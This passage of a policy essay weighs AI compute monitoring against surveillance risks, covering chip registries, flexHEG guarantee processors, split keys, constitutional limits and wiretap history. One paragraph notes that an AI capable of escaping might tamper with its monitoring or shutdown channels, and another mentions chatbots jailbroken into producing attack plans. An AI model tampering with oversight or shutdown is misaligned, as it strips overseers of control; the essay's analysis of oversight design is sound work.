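The online post *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* defends electricity controls as one safeguard among several. Safety tests may miss dangerous abilities and smugglers may get round chip controls, but a failure to cut the power would have different causes, so even a weak extra safeguard can help. The same reasoning would justify adding almost any monitoring system, so each addition needs its own estimate of how often it would help and how easily others could misuse it.

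### When building calmly lowers the risk of misuse

The pre-emption argument can be made exact. Let *a* be the chance that someone misuses a calmly built system, and *b* the chance that someone misuses a system built in haste, if one exists. Let *q* be the chance that a crisis leads a government to build the hasty system. A country that builds nothing in advance then faces a chance of misuse of *q* × *b*. If the calm system fully replaces the hasty one, building ahead lowers the chance of misuse only if

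*a* < *q* × *b*.

With *q* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.15. A calm system with a 10% chance of misuse would then be an improvement, but one with a 20% chance would make things worse, even though the hasty system's chance is 50%. Showing that calm projects are safer than hasty ones is therefore not enough, because the hasty project may never happen.

All three chances must cover the same period, which matters because a system on standby exists from the start. To stay below 0.15 over 20 years, during which governments change several times, the calm system's chance of misuse must average less than about 0.8% a year.

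Replacement may also be incomplete. Suppose that with the calm system in place there remains a chance *r* that a crisis brings the hasty one as well. If misuse of one system is independent of misuse of the other, the total chance of misuse becomes *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *b*, and building ahead helps only if

*a* < (*q* − *r*) × *b* ÷ (1 − *r* × *b*).

With *r* = 0.1, the upper limit on *a* falls from 0.15 to about 0.105, and with *r* = 0.2, to about 0.056. If the calm system does nothing to prevent the hasty one, no value of *a* is low enough. A crisis government might also keep the calm system but remove its safeguards. If this happened in half of all crises, and the altered system were as dangerous as a hasty one, this alone would add 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 to *a*, half of what the original inequality allows.

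The result depends heavily on what counts as misuse. If every search by a tax inspector counts, *a* could be close to 1 for any register that lasts 20 years, but if only the persecution of political opponents counts, it may be small in a stable democracy. The same definition has to apply to *b*. Abuses that a government could commit equally well with existing phone and bank records should not count. A list of chip-hours adds little to what the state can already learn about most people, whereas a system for searching everyone's chatbot conversations adds a lot.

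The inequality treats all misuse as equally bad and leaves out the cost of the system, the people who censor themselves because it exists, and above all the harm of the emergency. To include the emergency, let *p* be the chance of an AI disaster, *s* the share of disasters that only a system built in advance would prevent, and *D* the harm of a disaster divided by the harm of misuse. Building ahead then reduces expected harm if

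*a* < *q* × *b* + *p* × *s* × *D*.

Suppose *p* is 2%, the system prevents one disaster in ten (*s* = 0.1), and a disaster is 20 times as bad as misuse. The extra term is 0.02 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.04, which raises the ceiling from 0.15 to 0.19. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad, the extra term is 2, which raises the ceiling above 1, so the system would be worth building even if misuse were certain. This numerical version of Bostrom's third reply shows how a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any surveillance. But the extra term is zero if *s* is zero, so supporters need to show that the monitoring would work.

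### Which emergencies monitoring would detect

Chip and cloud records would be most useful against a company that secretly trains a very large model. A run that uses 100,000 chips for a month would be hard to disguise, and officials would have weeks to act. They would still need another way to judge whether the model was dangerous.

The hacking agent that Colgan and colleagues describe would probably escape the same monitoring. Its owner is a real company that pays its bills, so a know-your-customer check would find nothing wrong. A location check would find the chips where they should be, and the agent may need too few of them to reach any reporting threshold. The first sign would more likely be complaints from the hospitals. Customer records and a chip registry might give no warning, but they could then help investigators find the building. A registry of advanced chips would not cover an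 agent that had spread to ordinary office computers.

A company's own monitoring is better able to detect a model that misbehaves during research, because it has access to the model's reasoning and actions. It can also stop the job without waiting for a court. However, an AI system capable enough to escape might tamper with the monitoring or with the computers that carry shutdown orders. A central halt system that fails closed, as OpenAI's does, offers some protection against attempts to disable it, but doesn't help if the monitor wrongly reports no problem.

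The nearest AI equivalent of Bostrom's blogger would be someone who publishes a simple way to turn a freely downloadable model into a tool for making a pathogen. The warning might again be hours. Neither chip records nor a company's own monitoring would reveal what a person asks a model on a private computer. To catch that person, a state would have to observe private computers directly, as the universal surveillance in Bostrom's paper would. Detecting the emergencies with the shortest warning would therefore require far more intrusive monitoring than most AI proposals contain. Supporters of compute monitoring cannot rely on his figure of hours or days. They can argue instead that a secret training run lasts weeks while the hardware to expose it takes years to install, but this applies only to dangers that need a great many chips.

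## The case against standing monitoring capabilities

Opponents can accept that monitoring hardware takes years to install and still object to it, because whoever is in charge can also use a system built for an emergency at any other time. Five arguments support this objection. They come from different people, and someone can reject one and still accept the rest.

### Equipment outlasts intentions

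Julian Sanchez, a fellow at the Cato Institute, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Sanchez was replying, in a post for Cato, to two legal scholars, Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein, who had defended the programme in a newspaper. His post contains the example that Bostrom quotes, in which homes must have cameras that the police switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez objected even if the police always obeyed that rule, because the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful in the hands of people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Salon rarely sided with libertarians, but its article *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) called his post the most cogent analysis of the dispute its writer had read.

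In an earlier version of the example, in Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), Sanchez compared two societies with the same legal process but different equipment. The process allows police in the first society to install a camera in a home, and police in the second to activate a camera that every home already has. The legal protection is identical, but the police would probably watch far more people in the second society, because each extra use takes almost no extra resources.

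Sanchez's evidence came from an executive at the phone company Sprint, which had opened a web page where police could request a phone's location. The page received 8 million requests in about 13 months, or some 20,000 a day, and the executive said staff could never have handled that many themselves. The police must have tracked far fewer than 8 million people, because repeatedly checking one phone can generate hundreds of requests in a single investigation. Sanchez also gives no count from before the page opened. The executive's remark is still decent evidence that the labour of answering requests had limited police use of location data, although no law had set that limit.

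A close equivalent in AI would be a second processor in every chip that reports nothing until an official switches it on. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a government starts using these processors against its opponents. The chance that this happens at least once in 20 years is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

After five years the chance is about 10%, and after 40 years about 55%. The 2% is invented, and the real risk would probably be concentrated around wars and disputed elections. Still, the calculation shows how a small yearly risk adds up if nobody removes the equipment. The calmly built system in the earlier example would do more harm than good if its chance of misuse over 20 years exceeded 15%. At 2% a year, it would pass that limit in its ninth year.

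The best reply comes from the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, in Cato Unbound's *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (2014). The police in Washington own battering rams and can tap phones, and Wittes cannot know that they aren't raiding his house as he writes. He is confident that they aren't, because the law requires probable cause and other officials check that the police obey it. He applies the same reasoning to the National Security Agency, and wants critics to argue about the rules and leave the capabilities alone. Because other states spy on the internet every day, he regards giving up the capabilities as unilateral disarmament.

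Wittes's comparison suits hidden monitoring badly, though he is right that a capability is not the same as abuse. A family knows when the police have broken down its door, and it can sue, but a company doesn't know when an analyst has opened its rental records, so somebody inside the system has to notice. Sanchez cites reports by the Justice Department's Inspector General, who found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records, including false statements to a court and attempts by superiors to conceal violations. Insiders discovered the problem only after several years. The disarmament point is also weaker for AI, because most of the proposed equipment does not exist yet and a country can decline to build it without giving anything up.

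Relying on rules also requires knowing what they are. Pilon and Epstein had assured readers that the government could use intercepted content only for national security, but Sanchez pointed out that the statute lets agencies keep and share evidence of any crime. If two legal scholars who support a programme can miss an exception that large, it is worth checking the rules for exceptions when someone promises that AI monitoring has a single purpose.

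### Emergency powers without an emergency

Sanchez worried about what a later government might do with the equipment, whereas Frazier's concern is what state and federal officials may do now if fear of AI gets them used to invoking emergency powers before anything has happened.

The public can roughly check an emergency declaration for a flood, because people can see the water rise and fall. A predicted catastrophe has no visible end. If nothing happens for five years, an official can say that the emergency powers worked or that the danger still lies ahead, and either might be true. Voters may not demand much proof. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll, taken after a series of incidents with rogue AI in the summer of 2026, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted developers to pause.

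American law gives some grounds for the worry. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue in a chapter that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected speech. For example, a president who dislikes a chatbot's answers about an election could call the model unsafe and order its developer to suspend it. Scholars disagree about whether powers that grow in a crisis shrink afterwards.

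One reply is that the emergency has already begun. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) cites a test in which Government Accountability Office investigators posed as attackers. In less than 12 hours each, they got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. If she is right, Frazier's warning about acting too early is out of date.

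Her evidence is mixed. The chatbot plans are a serious danger, but a register of chips would not have revealed them. She also begins with the outages that had just hit banks and the National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Frazier's argument is most persuasive when a run of alarming events feels like an AI emergency before anyone knows what caused them.

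Another reply is to define the emergency beforehand. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) considers how China could do this. The country's emergency framework has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), and the paper suggests filling in the first two with a method AI companies already use. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release and plan safety measures in advance for each level of danger. If an emergency power depended on a test result, officials would find it harder to invoke it on a hunch, though whoever writes the test would still have a lot of discretion.

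Even some defenders of broad emergency powers would probably not extend them to a forecast. An article in Lawfare supports using emergencies to change the direction of policy, but only in severe crises that come from outside and mobilise the public, and it concedes that executives could abuse the opportunity. A catastrophe that experts only predict seems not to meet those conditions. Frazier does not oppose preparation as such, and *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) studied how state governments could continue to function after such an emergency. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should trigger emergency powers, and in particular whether a prediction should be enough.

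### Mandated access as a security weakness

Any mechanism that lets officials inspect or stop a chip would let a thief or foreign agency do the same if they took it over. Dean Ball rejects chips that would monitor and restrict their own computations for this reason in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He also doubts that any government could control all AI development, because new abilities spread so quickly to small developers, and he wants governance to aim for "a modicum of order". He still supports oversight. Under his plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

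Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, took a similar position in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because such built-in controls are permanent flaws that attackers would look for. He cited the Clipper chip, a US plan from the 1990s for encrypted phones to which the government would hold spare keys. Researchers found weaknesses in the design, and the plan failed. Reber did accept optional software that the customer controls, such as tools for monitoring a chip's performance.

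Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had questioned the company about supposed backdoors in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, and foreign customers are unlikely to buy chips that Washington can switch off. The engineering argument could still be correct. If millions of chips share a single mechanism, one stolen key or faulty server could affect all of them. If a fault in a licensing system stopped a million chips for a day, the owners would lose about $48 million in computing time at $2 per chip-hour, not counting their customers' losses. The security worry has a precedent, since intruders have taken over interception systems that phone companies built for the police.

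Other governments can also demand any access a manufacturer can give. In 2010 the United Arab Emirates threatened to restrict BlackBerry phones unless their maker gave the authorities easier access to encrypted messages. Weeks earlier, it had arrested an 18-year-old who used BlackBerry's messaging service to plan a protest about petrol prices. The company soon agreed to accommodate several authoritarian governments, according to Sanchez's essay for Cato Unbound. He thought this access was of little use against terrorists, who could install free encryption software on a laptop, and mainly exposed ordinary customers. A chip maker that had built a halt function for the American government would have trouble telling the Chinese government that one was impossible.

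The reply to the security argument is that the size of the weakness depends on what the mechanism can do. An intruder who took over a location server would learn where data centres are, but could not stop a chip or copy a model. Many chips can already sign statements about themselves, and their owners already trust Nvidia to supply software updates, a channel that a skilled attacker could also exploit. The security argument is therefore strong against remote shutdown and access to what a chip computes, but much weaker against location checks. A central register of customers carries a different risk, because foreign spies would want to steal it.

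### What the American Constitution would forbid

Part of the proposed monitoring may also be illegal in the United States. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the two most relevant constitutional provisions, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of speech.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a cloud provider may examine its customers' files for its own reasons and tell the police what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, or because the government compels it to, courts may treat it as a government agent, and the Amendment then applies. Appeals courts use different tests for this, and several have applied them in cases about images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller*, one of these courts held that Google was not a government agent, because the law required it to report such images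 when it knew of them but did not require it to look for them.

Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have passed for the same reason, since it covered training runs that providers already knew about. A rule that forced them to inspect training data would be much more doubtful, because the leading providers are not publicly known to do so for their own purposes. They could cite their existing bans on illegal use as an independent business reason for monitoring, but that reason is hard to believe if the monitoring began only when a new law required it.

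A customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data, and they offer confidential computing, which keeps the data unreadable to the provider even while a chip is processing it. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr argues that encryption is more like writing in code or translating a text, neither of which the Fourth Amendment has historically protected. His critics answer that anyone can learn a foreign language, but nobody can practically guess a modern encryption key. Lu finds support in two Supreme Court decisions, *Riley* (2014) and *Carpenter* (2018), which protected the contents and location records of mobile phones partly because they reveal so much. The courts have not settled the question for cloud data.

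The main obstacle for customers is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied it to the phone numbers a suspect had dialled, though not to what he said. Lu expects, by analogy, that records of how much compute a customer bought and used would be unprotected, but that encrypted training data would remain protected. A provider might try to remove that protection by writing consent to searches into its terms of service. Courts disagree about whether that works, and the three large providers' current terms leave customers in control of their data.

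The First Amendment applies because the government would be forcing providers to speak. The government may require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the burden is reasonable. Names, payment details and the length of a training run qualify. An assessment of whether a customer's model could help hackers probably doesn't, because it is partly a matter of opinion and the provider may be unable to see the model.

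Lu goes further and argues that an order to write decryption software would be compelled speech. The nearest precedent is Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 over software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, which ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way. Lu relies on older cases in which courts treated encryption code as expression, and adds that a provider's encryption expresses its promises to customers. Strict scrutiny would then apply, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn order. An order that opened everyone's data to find a few dangerous projects would fail that test.

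This is the least secure step in her analysis, though the Fourth Amendment argument does not need it. The court that issued *Bernstein*, one of the older decisions, later withdrew it, and both main cases concerned academics who wanted to share code. Other scholars, including Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, argue that the First Amendment does not cover code that merely makes a machine work. If it did, carmakers could object on free-speech grounds to an order to repair their braking software.

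Lu distinguishes objective usage metrics, which she thinks the government may collect, from the content of customers' work, which she thinks it generally may not force providers to open. She concedes that regulators limited to the first kind of data will learn less about which models are dangerous. But that data includes the names, payments and chip-hours that tax inspectors or immigration police would want. The Constitution might keep officials out of an encrypted model without stopping them from reusing a national register of customers for other purposes. Congress would then need to restrict such reuse by statute.

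### Cheap analysis of stored records

AI makes stored records more dangerous because people no longer have to read them for them to be useful. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. Surveillance is a clear example. Without AI, a government with a million stored conversations and 20 analysts can closely study only a few thousand of those conversations.

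At two minutes per conversation, human analysts would need about 33,000 hours to read a million conversations, which would cost about $1.7 million at $50 an hour. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that a model could answer a PhD-level science question for 0.04 cents. Even if reading a conversation costs ten times as much, a model could read all one million for $4,000. Ball expected in 2025 that any given ability would become about ten times cheaper within a year. Epoch AI's later estimate is 13 times, which would reduce the $4,000 to about $300 in a year.

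Language models also make records easier to link. In 2010 Sanchez observed that intelligence agents a few decades earlier might have liked to compare the readers of unsavoury publications with the members of suspicious groups, but had no practical way to. Databases made such comparisons practical for structured lists, and language models extend them to unstructured text. If a customer register showed only that a company with a bland name rented 800 chips in March, a model could compare the dates with job advertisements, conference talks and staff members' online posts, and make a good guess at which laboratory was behind the company and what it was building.

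As a result, keeping data can become riskier even if the law and the system stay the same. An agency might store ten years of safety alerts from chatbots and honestly promise that nobody looks at the old ones. For most of that time the promise would be easy to keep, because searching them would be too expensive. Once searching becomes affordable, only the rule against it protects the people in the archive, and the 2% yearly risk in the camera calculation would probably rise.

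Models make it inexpensive to read material in bulk, but even a low error rate then produces many false leads, as it does with software that sorts cloud jobs. An agency still needs people to check these leads, and a careless one may act on them without checking. The same technology could also help supervise the agency. An inspector who once sampled a few dozen database searches a month could have a model examine every one, if the agency keeps a complete log and the inspector has a right to see it.

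## The case for systems that can serve only one purpose

Nobody can search a record that doesn't exist, however easy it becomes to search stored ones. People who hold the middle position accept that some monitoring has to be in place before an emergency, but they want monitoring that can be used to answer one question about AI and is nearly useless for anything else.

The general idea is called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides it into five parts. Input privacy lets someone process information without being able to read it, and output privacy stops the recipient from inferring the data from the result. Input and output verification let the recipient check that the data and the result are genuine. Flow governance guarantees that the information continues to be used as intended. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing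 Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the same five parts to AI.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-developed hardware design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. FlexHEG is a version of the second, tamper-proof processor discussed earlier, which its designers call a guarantee processor. More broadly, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways for states to check each other's compliance with a treaty, and warns that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

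### Six ways to disclose less

A regulator that cares only about large training runs can ask for totals above a threshold. In a flexHEG system, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to any result the chip passes on. Chips send results back and forth, so a single running total would count some operations twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A running total would reach 5,000, but the true figure is 3,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip involved and updates a count only when a higher one arrives. For a million chips, the list of counts takes up about 30 megabytes.

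Attestation can reduce the total number of operations to a yes or no. The processor compares the total with the limit and signs a statement that the model took fewer operations than the limit. A chip could treat its location the same way, by measuring its distance from a server and reporting only that it is in a permitted area.

An attestation is only as reliable as the processor that signs it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them, and then computes a proof that a stated calculation on those data gives a stated result. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the data. But in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, two of flexHEG's designers call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable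 AI* (2026), seven basic operations account for most of the time it takes to produce a proof, so specialised hardware for those operations could speed this up.

Spot checks take fewer resources. An inspector can rerun some of the calculations a developer has declared. This works best if the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, because developers who cheat have so far been able to blame mismatches on small variations in AI outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software for running models gives identical results if the inspector knows a few settings, such as how many requests the chip was handling at once. But the inspector also needs the calculation's inputs, so keeping them private depends on rerunning it on a machine that both sides trust.

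With local processing and deletion, software checks the detailed log inside the data centre, sends out only the result and erases the log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an AI model running on site could do the checking, or that the log could stay sealed, like an aircraft's flight recorder, unless there is an incident. They also suggest rechecking old logs with better software to catch breaches that earlier checks missed, which would require keeping the logs. They roughly estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of log a second, or about 26 gigabytes a month. Storing that much costs little, so nobody will need to delete logs to save money.

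Splitting a key makes access depend on several people. Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Someone chooses a curve whose value at *x* = 0 is the key, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, but two points are compatible with every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and choose the rest of the curve at random. Whoever splits the key also has to destroy the original. A related method leaves the keys whole, and the chip carries out an order only if three of five authorised people have signed it.

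The last technique is to monitor only data-centre chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), recommended leaving out small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), even powerful gaming chips could probably be exempt, as long as nobody can stockpile them for use in large clusters.

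### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a certain cluster. The true figure is 7 × 10²⁵, so the answer is no. The method the regulator uses to check affects only what the regulator learns, because the developer already knows everything about its own work and the data centre's operator has the same billing and power records regardless.

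| Does the regulator learn this? | Raw logs | Totals | Yes-or-no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the run passed 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the run | Yes | Yes | Only that it was below 10²⁶ |
| How the developer built and trained the model | Largely | No | No |
| Training data | Fingerprints, or the data themselves in an audit | No | No |
| Other work on the cluster | Yes | Its total size | No |

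Anyone who later obtains the regulator's files, by court order or theft, learns what the regulator learned. Raw logs could let a rival copy the developer's methods or a film studio search for its films, while a yes-or-no proof would give them only a name, a date and the word "no". Every kind of record includes the name, because the regulator has to know whose cluster it is asking about. Hiding the workload therefore doesn't protect a foreign researcher whose employer is on the list.

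The developer could also cheat by declaring only part of its work. To rule this out, the system has to account for the whole cluster, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting. If the cluster has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, its capacity over 60 days is

100,000 × 5.18 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 20.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

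The developer declares 7 × 10²⁵ for training and 11 × 10²⁵ for answering users' questions, which leaves 2.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained. Even if all of that secretly went into the same model, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁵, still under the limit. But this holds only if the 11 × 10²⁵ was really used to answer users. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could claim to use 80% of a facility for that purpose while the whole site trained one model. The guarantee processors therefore have to check all the work on the cluster, including work the regulator has no interest in, so they monitor nearly everything even though very little information leaves the building.

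*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a way to detect undeclared work from outside the chips. The inspector captures all traffic in and out of the data centre and keeps a hash and a timestamp. If asked later, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The hashes would be of little use to a detective who did not already have the traffic. But a device has to read traffic to hash it, and with different software it might store a copy instead.

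A yes-or-no system can also reveal private information if the regulator can ask repeated questions and choose the limit each time. The regulator could ask whether the run exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ operations (yes), then 7.5 × 10²⁵ (no), and so on, halving the range with every question. After ten questions it would know the size of the run to within about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the original range. To keep the proof private, somebody has to fix the question in advance and limit how often the regulator may ask it.

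### Which routes the techniques close

The table applies the six techniques to the four routes of function creep.

| Technique | New purpose | Wider targets | New users | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals above a threshold | Partly blocks | No, the threshold can fall | Partly blocks | Leaves less to steal |
| Yes-or-no attestation | Blocks most, if the question is fixed | No | Leaves little of use to them | Leaves little to steal |
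| Zero-knowledge proof | Blocks most, if the question is fixed | No | Leaves little of use to them | Leaves little to steal |
| Local processing with deletion | Blocks for past data only | No | Blocks for past data only | Blocks for past data only |
| Split keys | Blocks if enough holders refuse | Blocks if changes need their consent | Blocks if enough holders refuse | Blocks a lone insider |
| Data-centre chips only | No | Blocks for chips that lack the hardware | No | No |

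Most of the techniques protect well against a dishonest analyst but poorly against expansion to more targets. Even if a proof reveals only one word about its subject, a government can demand it from a university as easily as from a large company. The strongest barrier to expansion is leaving the hardware out of consumer chips, because a government can't switch on a guarantee processor that a gaming card doesn't have. It could still require one in new cards. *International Security Applications* argues that such a requirement would achieve little, since recalling the existing cards would be impractical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, however, notes that dangerous training may become possible on cheaper hardware, which would expand the range of chips that need monitoring.

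A registry of chip owners may be harder to avoid than the designers first hoped. A July 2024 memo on the website of AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed flexHEGs as a way to do without chip registries, location tracking and human inspections, because each chip would check compliance by itself. Less than a year later, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and that inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. The single-purpose processor would then come with a registry that tax inspectors could also use.

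### Whoever signs the updates

The flexHEG hardware is not single-purpose. Petrie and Aarne require the guarantee processor to run general-purpose programs, and the IFP essay calls for it to adapt to "unforeseen future AI use cases". Only software therefore restricts it to one question, and whoever can sign a software update can change that question. An update might make every processor report whether a training run used any file on a list supplied by the film industry. Under one option, a chip would stop working if it had not installed a recent update, for example within three months.

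Petrie and Aarne's main safeguard is to have the processor reject any update that lacks enough valid signatures from different authorised parties. They suggest that a change to the whole system might need a large majority, while a change to a setting within a fixed range might need a smaller one. A compute threshold is a natural candidate for such a setting, so lowering it could be among the easiest changes to make. An update can also change who signs future updates. If three of five signatures were enough for this, three signatories could give one of themselves sole control over future updates.

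David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wants a stronger guarantee. In a talk published as *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said owners should be able to trust the hardware not to spy on them covertly "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". He proposed updates that permanently rule out certain future policies. Two months later, he, Petrie and others reported that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely in a formal language and enforce those definitions with a layer of firmware that nobody could later correct. The people in charge might also refuse to limit their own future options.

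Dalrymple also wants flexHEGs to work behind a one-way link, through which data can enter a site but physically cannot leave. This is a much better defence against surveillance, because no software update can make the link carry data out. But the chip also cannot report to a regulator over that link. It can only enforce rules on the spot, by blocking forbidden work, which gives whoever writes the rules a great deal of power. In an emergency, Dalrymple would let the authorities change the rules as often as every ten minutes, which leaves signatories little time to study what they are signing. A system that only reports cannot stop anyone's work, but it needs a channel through which information could leak.

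Petrie and colleagues prefer chips that only verify and never force an update on their owners. An owner who objected to a new check could keep the old software. They also discuss a "bill of rights" for chips that do enforce rules, which would always let small clusters run whatever their owners liked, even without a valid licence. But if this guarantee had a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a fix.

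### Laws that compel owners and key-holders

*International Security Applications* responds to the fear of surveillance by noting that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse, for instance if the demand was illegal. This is a good answer to secret or unlawful monitoring, but it fails when a legislature legalizes the new demand and punishes refusal. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a government could compel owners to share information even if the chip does not.

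The same applies to people who hold split keys. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1%. Now add a 5% chance that a new law compels all five at once. The total rises to about 5.8%, nearly all of it from the law. Adding a sixth or seventh holder in the same country would hardly reduce it, so it matters more whom the holders answer to than how many there are.

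Supporters would therefore spread the signatures among several states. This is a serious protection for a treaty between rivals, because the American Congress can't order a Chinese official to sign. But governments may still agree on purposes they all like, such as catching tax evaders. In a purely national system, a legislature is unlikely to give foreign governments a veto over its own police, so the protection would probably be weaker where ordinary policing is the main worry.

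*International Security Applications* gives two further replies. The first is that a verification system adds little to surveillance powers, since information technology already makes surveillance easy for a determined state. This is convincing for people's phones but much less so for an encrypted training run, which the state may currently be unable to read. The second is that governments will impose some oversight anyway once they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that flexHEGs would make it more private. This is a version of Bostrom's argument for building calmly, and it depends on flexHEGs being ready in time.

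### Designs that nobody has tested at scale

The technology for single-purpose systems may not be ready. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack. They expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes flexHEGs as conceptual. Some parts are further along, and engineers have used existing security features to build a prototype that tests a model while keeping the model secret from the examiner and the questions secret from the developer.

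The least private methods are also the easiest to build. Petrie and Aarne describe detailed logs with manual audits as relatively straightforward, whereas automatic checks that reveal only a yes or no need years of research. If an emergency came before that research was done, legislators might well adopt the logs as a temporary measure and promise to replace them later. Three of the six methods in Baker and colleagues' plan need no new equipment on the chips: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies' work. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

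Nobody has yet tried to divert a working flexHEG to another purpose, so there is no direct evidence that the design would prevent this. Contact-tracing apps, which governments built to competing designs during the pandemic, are a closer test of whether technical limits still work once the police want the data.

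## Wiretap interfaces and weapons inspections: capabilities installed in advance

Governments built access into telephone networks and arms treaties decades before anyone proposed building it into AI chips. In most of these cases, they built the access first, and its later uses eventually became public.

### The American wiretap law of 1994

The U.S. Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because digital exchanges and mobile phones were making calls harder to tap. On the old network, an officer could attach a wire to a suspect's line. CALEA required phone companies to keep interception possible whatever technology they used, and Congress authorised $500 million to help them adapt existing equipment.

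CALEA specifies what a network must be able to do and leaves the design to the industry. Under *47 USC 1002*, a carrier with a court order must be able to pick out one subscriber's communications, "to the exclusion of any other communications", and let the government intercept them as they happen. Each tap needs a court order or other lawful authorisation, and an employee of the phone company, not the police, has to switch it on. A carrier need not decrypt what its customers have encrypted unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.

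CALEA did not limit wiretaps to emergencies, and police used them for ordinary crimes from the start, mostly drug cases, so the law cannot show whether an emergency system would turn into a police tool. It does show how wiretap use changed after the equipment was in place. The federal courts' annual reports list 1,154 authorised wiretaps in 1994, 4,148 in 2015 and 2,406 in 2022, excluding national-security surveillance. Mobile phones and drug investigations may explain much of the rise. By contrast, police made millions of requests through Sprint's web page for locating phones. The two counts are not directly comparable, since a single wiretap order can cover thousands of calls, but they are consistent with the idea that requiring a judge to approve each order keeps the number of wiretaps down even when the equipment makes tapping easy.

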